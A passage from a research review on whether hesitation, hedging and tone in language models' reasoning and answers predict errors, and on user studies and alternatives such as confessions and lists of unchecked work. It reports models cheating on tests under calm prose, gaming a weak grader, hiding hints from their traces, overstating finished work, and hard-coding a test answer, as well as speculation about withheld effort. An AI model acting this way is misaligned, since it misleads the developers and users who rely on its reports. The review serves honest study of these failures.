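The same study found that longer traces contain more "forking" tokens, such as "maybe" and "wait", which occur where the model assigns substantial probability to several possible next words. Counting one such word often worked almost as well as measuring the length of the whole trace. "Maybe" worked best in seven of the ten sets, but the researchers picked the word for each set after seeing which one worked best.

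A quirk in a common training algorithm, GRPO, doesn't explain why length predicts errors. The algorithm divides each answer's reward or penalty by its length, so longer wrong answers incur a smaller penalty per token. Devic and colleagues trained a small model with and without this division. The AUROC of length rose from 0.558 to 0.585 with it and to 0.591 without it.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) measured length and hesitation words in eight open models, including Qwen3 with its reasoning switched on and off. The table compares these results with Devic and colleagues' results for one of their models.

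| Study | Signal | Models and questions | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devic and colleagues | Trace length | OpenThinker2-32B, ten sets | 0.62–0.81 |
| Devic and colleagues | Best single word for each set | OpenThinker2-32B, ten sets | 0.61–0.81 |
| Althoubi | Length | Eight models, open-ended mathematics | 0.76–0.97 |
| Althoubi | Length | Eight models, multiple choice | 0.52–0.80 |
| Althoubi | Count of "maybe", "wait", "perhaps" and similar | Qwen3-8B, mathematics (MATH-500) | 0.81 |

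Many of these figures are well above the 0.56 that *Wrong with Confidence* found for hedges in final answers, though the models and questions differ. Devic and colleagues concluded that length becomes informative only after a model is trained to reason. Althoubi disagrees, because on MATH-500 length was just as informative in models that weren't reasoning. Althoubi thinks the results differ because length varies much more on open-ended mathematics than on the mostly factual and multiple-choice questions Devic's team used.

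Lucky guesses also limit how well any signal can predict correctness on multiple-choice questions. Gemma 3 12B got 38.6% right on a hard set of four-option questions, where guessing alone would get 25%. Althoubi calculates that more than half of its right answers were probably lucky guesses. A trace that ends in a lucky guess looks like one that ends in an unlucky guess, so no signal taken from the model's output could have had an AUROC above 0.735.

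*SELFDOUBT* (2026) uses another method, dividing the number of hedges in a trace by the number of self-checks plus one. Six hedges and two checks give a score of 2, while six hedges and no checks give 6. Higher scores went with greater uncertainty in all 21 test runs, whereas the study describes trace length and stated confidence as inconsistent across models.

### Why difficulty can mislead

Hard questions make models more likely to hesitate and to be wrong, so hesitation can predict errors even if it has nothing to do with what went wrong in a particular answer. Suppose a model writes "hmm" in 20% of its traces on 100 easy questions and 80% of its traces on 100 hard ones, whether or not its answer is right. If it gets more of the hard questions wrong, "hmm" will predict errors across all 200 questions but not within either set.

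| Questions | Wrong answers with "hmm" | Right answers with "hmm" |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 of 10 (20%) | 18 of 90 (20%) |
| Hard | 48 of 60 (80%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
| All | 50 of 70 (71%) | 50 of 130 (38%) |

Across all 200 questions, an answer has a 50% chance of being wrong if the trace contains "hmm" and a 20% chance if it doesn't, and the AUROC is 0.66. But among the hard questions, the chance of error is 60% either way. The word would therefore help someone who asks a mixture of questions and can't tell which are hard, but not a mathematician who asks only hard ones. To test whether the word predicts errors independently of difficulty, a study has to compare answers to equally difficult questions.

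Vanhoyweghen and colleagues acknowledge that the words they list may be more common on harder problems. The list supports this, because it includes "four", "combination" and "positions", which don't express doubt. R1 got 78% of algebra problems right but only 58% of those in discrete mathematics, the field that includes counting combinations, so some of the words are probably signs of the topic.

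Controlling for length can also make the signal disappear. When Althoubi removed the part of the hesitation count that length could predict, its AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. Longer traces contain more of almost every word, so the count had mostly been measuring length. Length may itself be just a sign of difficulty. Devic and colleagues sorted 10,000 mathematics problems by GPT-4o's difficulty ratings and found that length still predicted errors better than chance within each level. However, problems at the same level can still differ in difficulty for a particular model.

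Across all their language models and questions, Nyandwi and colleagues found that accuracy was 13.9 points lower when a trace contained expressions of doubt. They then used the tightest control, which is to compare several attempts at the same question, by having Qwen3-4B attempt each of 250 mathematics problems eight times. In the ordinary version of the model, attempts containing doubt were 9.4 points less accurate than other attempts at the same problem, but in the version trained for reasoning they were no less accurate. This is what we would expect if reasoning training had made hesitation a habit and therefore a weaker sign of error, although the result comes from one small model.

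In the reasoning version, attempts in which the model revised an earlier step were 26.7 points more accurate than other attempts at the same problem. A reader who treated every change of approach as a warning would therefore often distrust the better attempts.

Other controlled results are mixed. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) adjusted for the question and the length of the trace, and found that hedges were denser in traces with wrong answers on one set of puzzles, with no clear difference on another. *Know When to Stop* (2026) compared traces of similar length and found that repeated calculations and contradictions were more common in those with wrong answers. A reader could notice these signs even if the tone were calm, because they are in the content of the reasoning.

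### Reasoning that leaves out the real reason

A trace can also leave out what led the model to its answer. Researchers test this by adding a hint to the prompt, such as a note that the answer is C. If the model switches to C but the note doesn't appear in its trace, the trace has left out the real reason for the answer.

In *Unspoken Hints*, Marioriyad, Adim and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) found that models often mentioned hints given as equations but often adopted a bare answer without saying so. The models also tended to acknowledge a hint when the prompt invited them to agree with the user, and to rely on it silently when the prompt presented it as a leak. This is unhelpful because users already know what they suggested but may not know that a document contains a leaked answer. Wrong hints sharply reduced accuracy on tasks where the models were already weak, so a user could read an orderly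 derivation of a wrong answer and see no sign that the model had copied it. The same problem arises with Claude, whose reasoning was composed while it cheated on coding tests.

Disclosure rates in these experiments depend on who decides what counts as disclosure. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) used a small OpenAI model to judge whether traces admitted that a hint had influenced the answer, and compared its judgments with people's. People agreed with only 36% of the admissions it reported, and it found only 31% of the admissions that people found. Given its overall accuracy of 80%, this implies that it reported admissions in about 14% of traces, close to the 16% or so in which people found them, even though most of the admissions it reported were mistaken. With GPT-4o as the judge, people agreed with 80% of the reported admissions, and the study's overall trends stayed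 much the same. The study also argues that a trace can reflect a model's reasoning faithfully without mentioning the hint, so a low disclosure rate doesn't prove that the rest of the trace is false.

### Doubt that doesn't reach the answer

Even if hesitation in a model's reasoning is informative, it helps users only if they see it. Users may see only a summary of the reasoning, or only the answer. A summary could describe every step accurately and still leave out every "wait" and "maybe".

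The results on Humanity's Last Exam suggest that models also leave doubt out of their answers. About 20% of the sentences in a typical reasoning trace contained a hedge, compared with 10% on Omni-MATH. R1's accuracy on the exam was 9% and its calibration error was 78 points, so if it was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence was about 87%. The same calculation gives about 93% for Omni-MATH. On the exam, hedging in the reasoning was twice as common and accuracy was far lower, but estimated stated confidence was only about 6 points lower.

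These averages don't show how often answers omitted doubt expressed in their own traces. The researchers also counted words such as "should" and "usually" as hedges, and these may be more common in some subjects than others. An answer doesn't need to mention doubt that the model has resolved. If a model hesitates between 1930 and 1932 and then works out that only 1932 fits the question, it can reasonably state 1932 without a hedge. To measure how often answers omit unresolved doubt, researchers would have to find traces that end with doubt and check whether the answers mention it.

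If a model randomly leaves unresolved doubts out of its answers, the effect is the same as when later training removes hedges at random. In the earlier example, 14% of unhedged answers were wrong before any hedges were lost. If only one in four doubts reached the answer, 23% of unhedged answers would be wrong, almost the same as the model's overall error rate of 25%.

Developers may also train hesitation out of the reasoning traces, since it makes them longer and more expensive. *Know When to Stop* proposes discouraging self-reflection that leads to wrong answers while keeping the kind that corrects errors. If this works, the model should make fewer mistakes, but its remaining mistakes will come with less visible hesitation.

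## How users read confidence, hesitation and fluency

A well-placed hedge helps only if the user notices it, interprets it roughly as intended and acts on it. Experiments on readers suggest that wording changes how much people trust an answer, usually by a small amount, but less reliably helps them decide which answers to trust.

### Trust, agreement and accuracy

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) separates trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is the choice to act on a model's answer. Reliance is appropriate if the answer is right. Researchers can therefore measure how much people say they trust an answer, how often they agree with it, and how often their final decision is correct. A hedge can lower trust and agreement without improving decisions.

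Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and a user who rejects an answer finds the right one by other means 40% of the time. The table shows how well the user does in three cases, using invented rates of agreement.

| | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | Final decisions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 90% | 90% | 67% |
| Hedges placed at random | 70% | 70% | 61% |
| Hedges mostly on wrong answers | 90% | 40% | 73% |

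With random hedges, the user accepts 21 wrong answers instead of 27, which an experimenter might report as a success. But the user also rejects 21 right answers instead of 7, and so makes more mistakes overall.

The benefit of good hedges depends on what the user can do after rejecting an answer. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which people also struggled with the cases on which the AI had low confidence, so their decisions didn't improve. If the user in the table could find the right answer to only 10% of the questions the model got wrong, the gain from well-placed hedges would fall from six points to about one and a half.

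A reliable model doesn't guarantee good decisions either. Machine Learning for Science (2026) reports a study in *Nature Medicine* in which chatbots working alone got the right medical answer almost 95% of the time. People who used the same chatbots got the right answer less than 35% of the time, no better than people without them. Tone may have had little to do with this, since people can also ask their questions poorly.

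### One phrase, many probabilities

In 1951 a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for it, had meant about a 65% chance. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, as he recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). If a model's users differ as much as these analysts did, the same hedge will lead one user to check an answer and another to accept it.

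In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) found only moderate agreement on a much coarser scale. For each of five languages, three annotators labelled answers from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, as expressing weak, moderate or strong certainty. Agreement, measured by kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.45 in English, 0.44 in French, 0.38 in German, 0.37 in Japanese and 0.26 in Mandarin. If the annotators had used the three labels equally often, a kappa of 0.45 would mean that any two of them agreed on about 63% of answers.

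The annotators mostly agreed about weak expressions such as "I think" but disagreed about where moderate certainty ends and strong certainty begins. So users may recognise clear doubt but differ over how reassuring they find a phrase like "most likely".

A percentage avoids the vagueness of words, but people still have to decide what it is a percentage of. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who used AI at least weekly. Some took a chatbot's percentage to be the chance that its answer was correct. Others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One participant thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. Several participants switched between interpretations during the interview.

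These interpretations call for different behaviour. Someone who thinks "85%" means that 85% of the statements are accurate should expect one or two errors in an answer that makes ten claims, while someone who thinks it means "already checked" would expect none.

Most of the eight preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence", although some found the numbers vague because nobody had explained how the system calculated them. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who use AI at least monthly, and 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot is not confident about health advice. Yet asking the chatbot for its confidence was among the least common ways of checking an answer. Respondents more often searched online or reviewed the chatbot's sources.

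### What stated confidence changes

Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults. Each person studied one screenshot of a chatbot's answer for at least 30 seconds. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood pressure drug, and the answer was right or wrong. Some screenshots showed no indicator of reliability, or only sources. The others also showed high or low confidence, through a label, a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%) or the wording of the answer. In the hedged plant answer, for example, the chatbot warned that few sources gave the same instructions and told the user to double-check.

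People who saw high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.62 for people who saw low confidence. The same groups gave right answers an average of 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so stated confidence affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was true. The researchers found no sign that stated confidence had a different effect on right and wrong answers, or that wording had a different effect from labels and percentages.

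The experiment measured how far confidence statements sway people. It couldn't test whether the statements help people tell right answers from wrong ones, because the researchers attached high and low confidence to both. Without reliable help, people were poor at telling them apart, and the gap between their ratings of right and wrong answers was only 0.16 standard deviations across the whole experiment. If the ratings follow bell curves of equal width, this gap corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.55, close to the 0.56 that Sadi, Tasin and colleagues found for models' unprompted hedges.

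On the next screen, participants learned whether the answer was right. After that, the type of indicator they had seen no longer affected their trust or their impression of the chatbot. The gap in trust between right and wrong answers grew from 0.08 to 1.94 standard deviations.

Trust fell by an average of 0.57 points among people who had seen high confidence and 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence. Warren and colleagues suggest that people judge a confident error harshly because the indicator raised their expectations. But the drop could be larger even without harsher judgment, because people who saw high confidence probably started with more trust and so had further to fall to reach the same level.

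Misleading confidence can do lasting harm, because outside an experiment users rarely see the correct answer afterwards and often act on their first impression. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* cites Rechkemmer and Yin's finding that a model's stated confidence affects whether people believe its answers are correct, but that the accuracy they observe has a stronger effect on whether they accept those answers. A programmer who runs a model's code every day can learn how far to trust its confidence, but someone who asks it about a rare illness once a year gets too little feedback to do so.

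Stated certainty can also affect how sure people are of their own decisions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which about 208 people made decisions with AI advice and rated their confidence in them from 1 to 7. Their ratings averaged about 5.9 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. Whether the advice was correct made a smaller difference, about 0.14 points compared with 0.25 for certainty. Partial eta squared, the share of otherwise unexplained variation that a factor accounts for, was 0.12 for certainty and 0.03 for correctness.

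### Hedges in the model's own words

In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), one of the first large experiments on hedges in language models' answers, Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the search engine's answers contained first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker, statistically nonsignificant effects.

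*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* describes less encouraging research, in which hedging reduced people's confidence and how often they accepted answers, but didn't make their decisions more accurate. We would expect this if people became more suspicious of both right and wrong answers. The two results could differ because of which answers had hedges, how the researchers phrased the hedges, or how well people could answer without the AI.

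A 2025 study by Mark Steyvers and colleagues, *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested hedges that did carry information. Participants read a model's answer with an explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was right. They overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its usual explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The researchers then reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence. This improved both the calibration of people's estimates and their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, according to Ashbach (2025) in *UC Irvine study finds mismatch between human perception and reliability*.

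This is the most direct evidence here that an informative tone can improve users' judgement. But if a model has high confidence in a false claim, wording that matches that confidence can't alert users to the error.

Readers also adjust for how much hedging they expect. Rathi and colleagues showed bilingual people difficult geography questions from a set of 60, each with the beginning of a model's answer, such as "I think it's...". For each question, participants chose whether to rely on the model or look up the answer themselves. The same people were significantly more likely to rely on hedged answers in Japanese than in English.

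Hedges such as "I think" are more common in ordinary Japanese, so a Japanese reader has less reason to treat one as a sign of real doubt. Models also hedged more in Japanese. When instructed to express its certainty, GPT-4o used weak expressions in 59% of its Japanese answers and about 4% of its English ones. Rathi and colleagues found that Japanese readers discounted these hedges enough to cancel out the extra protection from errors that more frequent hedging might have given them.

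They also cite earlier work in which people relied on plain answers even more than on emphatic ones such as "I'm certain it's...". This is a problem because most of the models' wrong answers in Sadi and colleagues' test were plain statements.

### Fluent and friendly errors

Users respond to aspects of tone unrelated to doubt. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, who told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant submitted one question from a prepared list, received false information in a style that was more conversational for some than for others, and rated the chatbot's credibility. People found the false information more credible when the style was more conversational, even when it included a claim that ginger can treat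 cancer better than chemotherapy.

Liao and Sundar suggest that a conversational style has this effect because it weakens people's usual assumption that machines lack human intuition and judgement. All the chatbot's answers were false, so the experiment can't show whether the style made people worse at telling true advice from false or made them trust everything more. Either would harm users when the advice is false, but greater trust in good advice could help them.

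The researchers also randomly varied how people could check the information. Some saw only a small icon warning that it might be wrong. Others had to click a verification button before continuing, could click one if they wished, or had no means of checking. The icon alone didn't reduce trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of those given the optional button clicked it, but they may have been more suspicious from the start, so its effect is hard to judge.

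Communication scientists at Radboud University found that users rate an eloquent system that gives incorrect information as highly as a curt system that gives correct answers, according to the university's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*. This is worrying for anyone choosing between two assistants, because the more eloquent one may seem as good as the more accurate one.

Users may still notice errors even if they rate a fluent wrong answer as highly as a curt correct one. For example, they might give a fluent correct answer 8 out of 10, a fluent wrong answer 6, a curt correct answer 6 and a curt wrong answer 4. In both styles, they have taken off two points for the error. We can measure how well users detect errors only by comparing right and wrong answers that are equally fluent.

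### Why frequent warnings lose their effect

Part of the reason is that checking an answer isn't always worth the time. Suppose checking takes five minutes and a missed error wastes 30 minutes. Checking then saves time on average only if the chance of error is above 5/30, or about 17%.

Suppose the model in the earlier example, which hedges on 60% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones, gets only 10 of 100 answers wrong. It hedges 24 answers, six of which are wrong, so a hedged answer has a 25% chance of error and is worth checking. Suppose a later version hedges on 80% of its wrong answers and 60% of its right ones. It hedges eight of the ten wrong answers, two more than before, but it now hedges 62 answers in total, and only 13% of those are wrong. Checking them no longer saves time, and a user who sensibly stops doing so gets no benefit from the eight correct warnings.

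Users don't do this calculation, but they can learn something similar from experience. Even with the first version, three out of four checks find nothing wrong. Once users stop checking, they no longer learn whether hedges predict errors, so they may not notice if a later model hedges much more selectively.

Hospitals have long had this problem with software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions. In a 2006 review of 17 papers, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of these decisions were probably right, since the software also warns about risks the doctor has already considered. But a doctor who gets used to dismissing alerts can easily dismiss an important one.

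A warning that accompanies every answer can't help users choose which answers to check, so they have little reason to keep reading it. This may partly explain why the icon in Liao and Sundar's experiment had no effect. Each participant saw the icon only once, too briefly to tire of it during the experiment, but they may already have been used to such notices from other chatbots.

Short experiments can make frequent hedging look better than it is. Warren and colleagues' interviewees said that low confidence on a correct answer would be confusing but acceptable, while high confidence on a wrong answer would seriously damage their trust, so the researchers suggest that cautious indicators may be preferable. That is reasonable advice for a single answer, but over hundreds of answers, each unnecessary hedge makes users less likely to check when they see the next one. An experiment that shows each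 person one screenshot can't measure this effect.

### Strained wording

These experiments varied confidence, hedging, fluency and conversational style, but none tested whether people become more careful when an answer sounds frustrated or desperate. Martorell and Bianchi showed that a language model can often detect another model's steered mood from its wording, but it only had to compare the mood of two replies, and this doesn't show that people can do the same.

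Users might treat frustration in an answer as a sign of trouble, as they would with a colleague, or dismiss it as a quirk of the software. The frustration could even make them trust the answer more. If a conversational style makes false advice more credible by making a chatbot seem less like a machine, an anguished apology might too.

An experiment could test whether programmers notice strain in a coding agent's report and whether it helps them catch shortcuts. Researchers would take real reports, some from agents that had used shortcuts, and write a calm and a strained version of each with the same factual content. Programmers would then decide which reports to investigate. If they investigated more of the strained ones, that would show they had noticed the tone. To find out whether the tone was useful, the researchers would have to use reports in which strain occurred naturally and count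 how many more shortcuts the programmers caught for the same amount of checking.

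## Whether tone should carry the warning

Even if users could learn to recognise strain in a model's writing, developers would have to decide whether to leave it there. Some researchers want models to show the internal states that affect their behaviour, others want to remove the causes of distress, and a third group doubts that such signs are evidence of anything. A model or its developer can also warn users in several more explicit ways.

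### Letting the strain show

When researchers steered Claude towards desperation, it sometimes cheated while writing calm prose that would not have alerted a reader. Anthropic wants to avoid making such cases more common. It argues that if an internal state changes what a model does, people are "better served by systems that visibly express" that state than by systems that learn to hide it. Training a model not to sound desperate might leave the desperation in place and teach the model to mask it. Anthropic calls this "a form of learned deception" and worries that it could spread to other behaviour.

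Jhaveri and colleagues add that these states may help a model decide when to persist, change its approach or give up. A model without them would be harder to predict and wouldn't necessarily act more safely.

Masking is a risk, but it hasn't been established so far. When Soligo and colleagues trained Gemma to sound calm, measures of negative emotion inside the model fell too. But they point out that Gemma's incoherent breakdowns may mean it can't control what it expresses. The result may not carry over to a more capable model, which might learn to hide its state.

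The argument that developers should avoid training away strained wording doesn't imply that users should rely on tone. A developer can stop penalising such wording, so that researchers can still study it, without telling users that a calm reply is safe to trust.

### Removing the cause

Soligo and colleagues treat distress as a fault in its own right, so on their view, keeping it as a warning to users would mean leaving a fault in the model. Besides the breakdowns, they describe a Gemini Flash reply to a user that read, "I will no longer attempt to generate a prompt based on your feedback." They speculate that more capable models could withhold effort on frustrating tasks, or refuse safety-critical instructions from users they classify as hostile.

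Soligo and colleagues regard their retraining of Gemma as a stopgap and would prefer to prevent the problem earlier in training. Anthropic agrees, and suggests adding examples of resilience and composure to the pretraining data and teaching models not to associate failing tests with desperation. Both groups therefore oppose changing only the wording. Soligo and colleagues also warn against training emotion out of a model's reasoning, because that emotion may help people monitor the model. They are unsure whether a model under attack should show no emotion at all.

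Reducing a model's distress can make it worse at finding and fixing errors. Jhaveri and colleagues trained one version of Gemma on 15,172 invented documents that presented failure as a normal part of long projects. After seven rejections, this version misbehaved about 26% of the time, compared with 65% for the original. But its repair rate for corrupted reasoning steps was 23 percentage points lower, and it flagged 21% of correct solutions for fixing, up from 10%. Versions trained on calmly narrated solutions became slightly worse at repairing errors, but those also trained on examples of finding and fixing a mistake became slightly better.

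A model with a steady voice can therefore still work carefully, but developers have to train for that separately. They also have to train the model to state its doubts, because removing distress doesn't teach it to do so.

### Whether such signs prove anything

Xiao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Welfare Is Bullshit*, criticize attempts to measure such states on different grounds. They argue that developers build both the system and the signs by which people judge it, so if verbal distress counts as evidence, training can increase or reduce that evidence. They cite an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a frontier model on about 600 questions and answers asserting that it was conscious. The model's preferences then shifted on 20 subjects that the training hadn't mentioned, including shutdown and the privacy of its thoughts. The paper takes no position on whether AI systems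 could have welfare.

They argue that several signs agreeing wouldn't be conclusive, because training can change all of them together. A developer can train a model so that its signs all support the same false conclusion, which a coached person can't do with their hormones, brain activity and behaviour.

They also argue that no outside event exposes a bad welfare measure. After an automated system in Michigan wrongly accused more than 34,000 people of benefit fraud, a lawsuit forced changes to it. A welfare score that misses real suffering has no comparable consequence, so nobody has to correct it.

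Jhaveri and colleagues reply that the states they study exist only insofar as they help explain behaviour, so researchers can test for them without settling whether a model feels anything. They propose three tests:

- Independent measures of the state should move together.
- The state should predict behaviour outside the setting that produced it.
- If training appears to change the state, the retrained model should still differ from the original when both continue the same conversation.

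Gemma only partly met the first two, while its retrained versions met the third. Jhaveri and colleagues concede that if training can remove one expression of a state without changing anything else, there was never a useful state to talk about.

Only half of Xiao and colleagues' argument applies to tone as a warning of error. Developers can create or remove a nervous tone, but reliability can be tested externally, because people can observe wrong answers and failed programs. Anyone with enough records can check whether a model's nervous answers contain more errors than its calm ones. The result is valid only for the version of the model that produced the records, since further training may change the tone.

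### A separate report trained for honesty

Developers ask for honesty in general terms in their written policies. *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) describes the character Anthropic wants its model to have, which includes being helpful "while also being honest, thoughtful, and caring about the world". Independent notes on the document, also titled *Claude’s Constitution*, list calibration among its standards of honesty. OpenAI wants its models to follow its policies, including the Model Spec, and to report truthfully on what they did.

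A policy doesn't show whether a model has complied with it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes one way to find out, which is to ask the model for a confession. After the main answer, a system message prompts the model to list the instructions that the answer should have followed, assess whether it followed each one, and note any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. During training, a reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the main answer. A model that cheats and admits it therefore keeps its reward for cheating and gets another for the admission.

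*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why this might work even when the grader is easy to fool. Suppose a coding task is so hard that an honest solution has a 10% chance of passing, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so the trick earns more reward on average. If the model then denies cheating, the denial might also fool the grader half the time. But the model can prove that it cheated by pointing to the trick in its code. If the grader accepts such admissions more than half the time, confessing earns more reward on average than denying.

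OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations it concealed or missed depends on how often it broke its instructions. That share would be 11% if the model broke them in 40% of cases, and 44% if it broke them in 10%.

In another experiment, users asked for sentences of particular lengths, and the grader was bad at counting words. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words, which often fooled the grader. The same weak grader scored the model's confessions, but they still became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly all its failures.

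When the model failed to confess, it was mostly because it was confused, for example by ambiguous instructions, or hadn't noticed its mistake. Confessions should therefore work better for deliberate shortcuts than for errors the model doesn't suspect. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer honestly about everything the format covers and still omit a problem nobody thought to ask about. In a follow-up, training made admissions more explicit on most tests. The exception was a test of deliberate underperformance, where the model often admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't explain why.

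*Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out that a model can include proof when it admits a problem, but its report that everything is fine is as hard to verify as the original answer. The reward for honesty may therefore weaken as models get better at predicting which false statements will go undetected.

Confession training also changes the network that writes the main answers, which could affect their quality. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest reporting in an adapter, a small set of added weights that is off while the model writes its main answer.

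### Percentages, plain lists and internal readings

A stated percentage is quicker to read than a written admission of uncertainty. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested how well stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. On 100 trivia questions, two model families had AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, much higher than most results for hedges. But the models made only nine and eight errors, so these estimates are imprecise. When the researchers asked for confidence in the same answers again, using equivalent prompts, the stated confidence crossed an 80% threshold for 4% to 9% of the answers. A percentage also doesn't tell the user what to check.

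The warning should come from a plain list of what the model didn't finish or check instead of its tone. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared coding agents' final reports with records of their work. The records contradicted nine reports, and in all nine the agent claimed to have completed the task. They contradicted none of the 21 reports in which the agent admitted partial completion or failure. With so few admissions, the true rate of contradictions among them could be as high as 13%, but an admission seems far more trustworthy than a claim of success.

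Getting agents to admit such gaps is difficult. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real coding sessions and found that 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after users challenged them, 69% overstated the success of the work. One agent had tested a plugin only against a simulated version of OpenCode, the program it was meant for, but assured the user that the plugin would start normally. The plugin hung when the user tried it. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent should have reported the test it ran and added, "Startup in OpenCode remains to be checked."

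A list like this takes seconds to read, while sorting out a disputed report took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded response and running time. An agent's list can be false or incomplete, but people and programs can check each statement against the record of edits and commands. Yang and colleagues built a detector to do this. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct.

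Plain admissions can also disappear in training. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) took a small model that already tended to admit failure and trained it 20 separate times on number puzzles, rewarding only correct solutions. The 20 models solved similar shares of the puzzles, from 34% to 49%, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. Tiny differences in how the hardware rounded numbers could change how often a model admitted failure. Smaller tests on Gemma and Phi models didn't show such a large spread.

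The researchers found two ways to make behaviour more consistent. The first was to penalise the model for drifting from its original behaviour on failed attempts. This roughly halved the variation in admissions but made the small model somewhat less accurate. The second was an explicit rule, which they tested with the phrase "Thanks for the question." When nothing in the prompt determined whether the model should use the phrase, its frequency ranged from 0% to 90% across training runs. When a marker in the prompt determined this, 19 of 20 models still followed the rule perfectly at the end of training. A required list of unchecked items might therefore persist through training better than a tone that follows no rule, although the researchers didn't test such a list.

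Developers could also read the model's internal states. Anthropic suggests tracking activity linked to desperation or panic, and examining the model's output more closely when that activity spikes. A model can't lower such a reading by choosing calmer words, but further training can change the activations. In Gemma, such readings predicted rule-breaking only slightly better than chance. They seem more suitable for developers, who can look through the records after a spike, than for users, who would see one more unexplained number.

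| Warning | Accuracy | Ease of faking | Cost to the user | Survival under further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | Weak in most tests | Very easy | Quick to read, but the user has to find the problem | Poor; 280 pairs of answers transformed Gemma's tone |
| Stated percentage | Good on some factual questions | Easy in one answer, but detectable over many | Quick to read, but the user has to find the problem | Better if training keeps rewarding accurate confidence |
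| List of what was not checked | High for admitted gaps, but it may omit others | Harder, because records can contradict it | A few lines that direct the user's checking | Unstable unless training requires or rewards it |
| Confession | Good in early tests, mainly for violations the model has noticed | Admissions are easy to verify, but clean reports are not | A second report to request and read | Promising, but untested at large scale |
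| Internal reading | Varies, and weak for shortcuts in Gemma | Hard through wording alone | High unless a developer interprets it | Needs retesting after each round |

### An agent that special-cased a test

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a date parser that fails one of its 40 tests. The failing test uses 29 February 2028. After several attempts, the agent adds a line that recognises this exact date and returns the expected answer. All 40 tests now pass, but the parser still gets other leap days wrong.

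"All 40 tests pass" would be true but misleading. An honest report would contain a sentence like this:

> All 40 tests pass, but I did not fix the leap-year bug. I hard-coded the answer for 29 February 2028, the date in the failing test, so other leap days will still fail.

A report that only sounds nervous might read: "All 40 tests pass now, I think, but this was a tricky one and I'm a little worried about it." This leaves out what the agent did, that the bug is still there, and which dates it affects. A developer who notices the worry will probably rerun the tests. They will pass, and the developer may conclude that the worry was unfounded.

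The nervous tone also casts doubt on the correct parts of the work. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that claimed to have added a tooltip in seven places but had left out one button. They recommend a correction that names the missing button and still reports the successful changes, because withdrawing the whole claim would hide real progress.

The other warnings would help to different degrees. A confidence percentage would reveal the problem only if it referred to whether the parser handles every date, since the agent could accurately report 99% confidence that the tests pass. A list of what the agent left unchecked might include "I did not test other leap days", which would lead the developer to the bug but could still leave out the hard-coded answer, so the list should also state how the agent got the failing test to pass. In a confession, the agent should mark the request to fix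 the parser as unmet and point to the line it added. A reading of the model's internal activity might spike as the agent considered hard-coding the answer, so a developer would know when to look but not what to look for.

### The risk of rewarding tone

Rewarding tone more cleverly may not fix the nervous report's shortcomings, because a reward for tone doesn't by itself change the incentive to cheat. Suppose the agent earns 1 point for passing the grader's checks and a bonus of 0.2 for sounding worried. Suppose also, as in Barak and colleagues' example, that an honest solution passes 10% of the time and a trick passes 50% of the time.

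| | Calm tone | Worried tone |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Trick | 0.5 | 0.7 |

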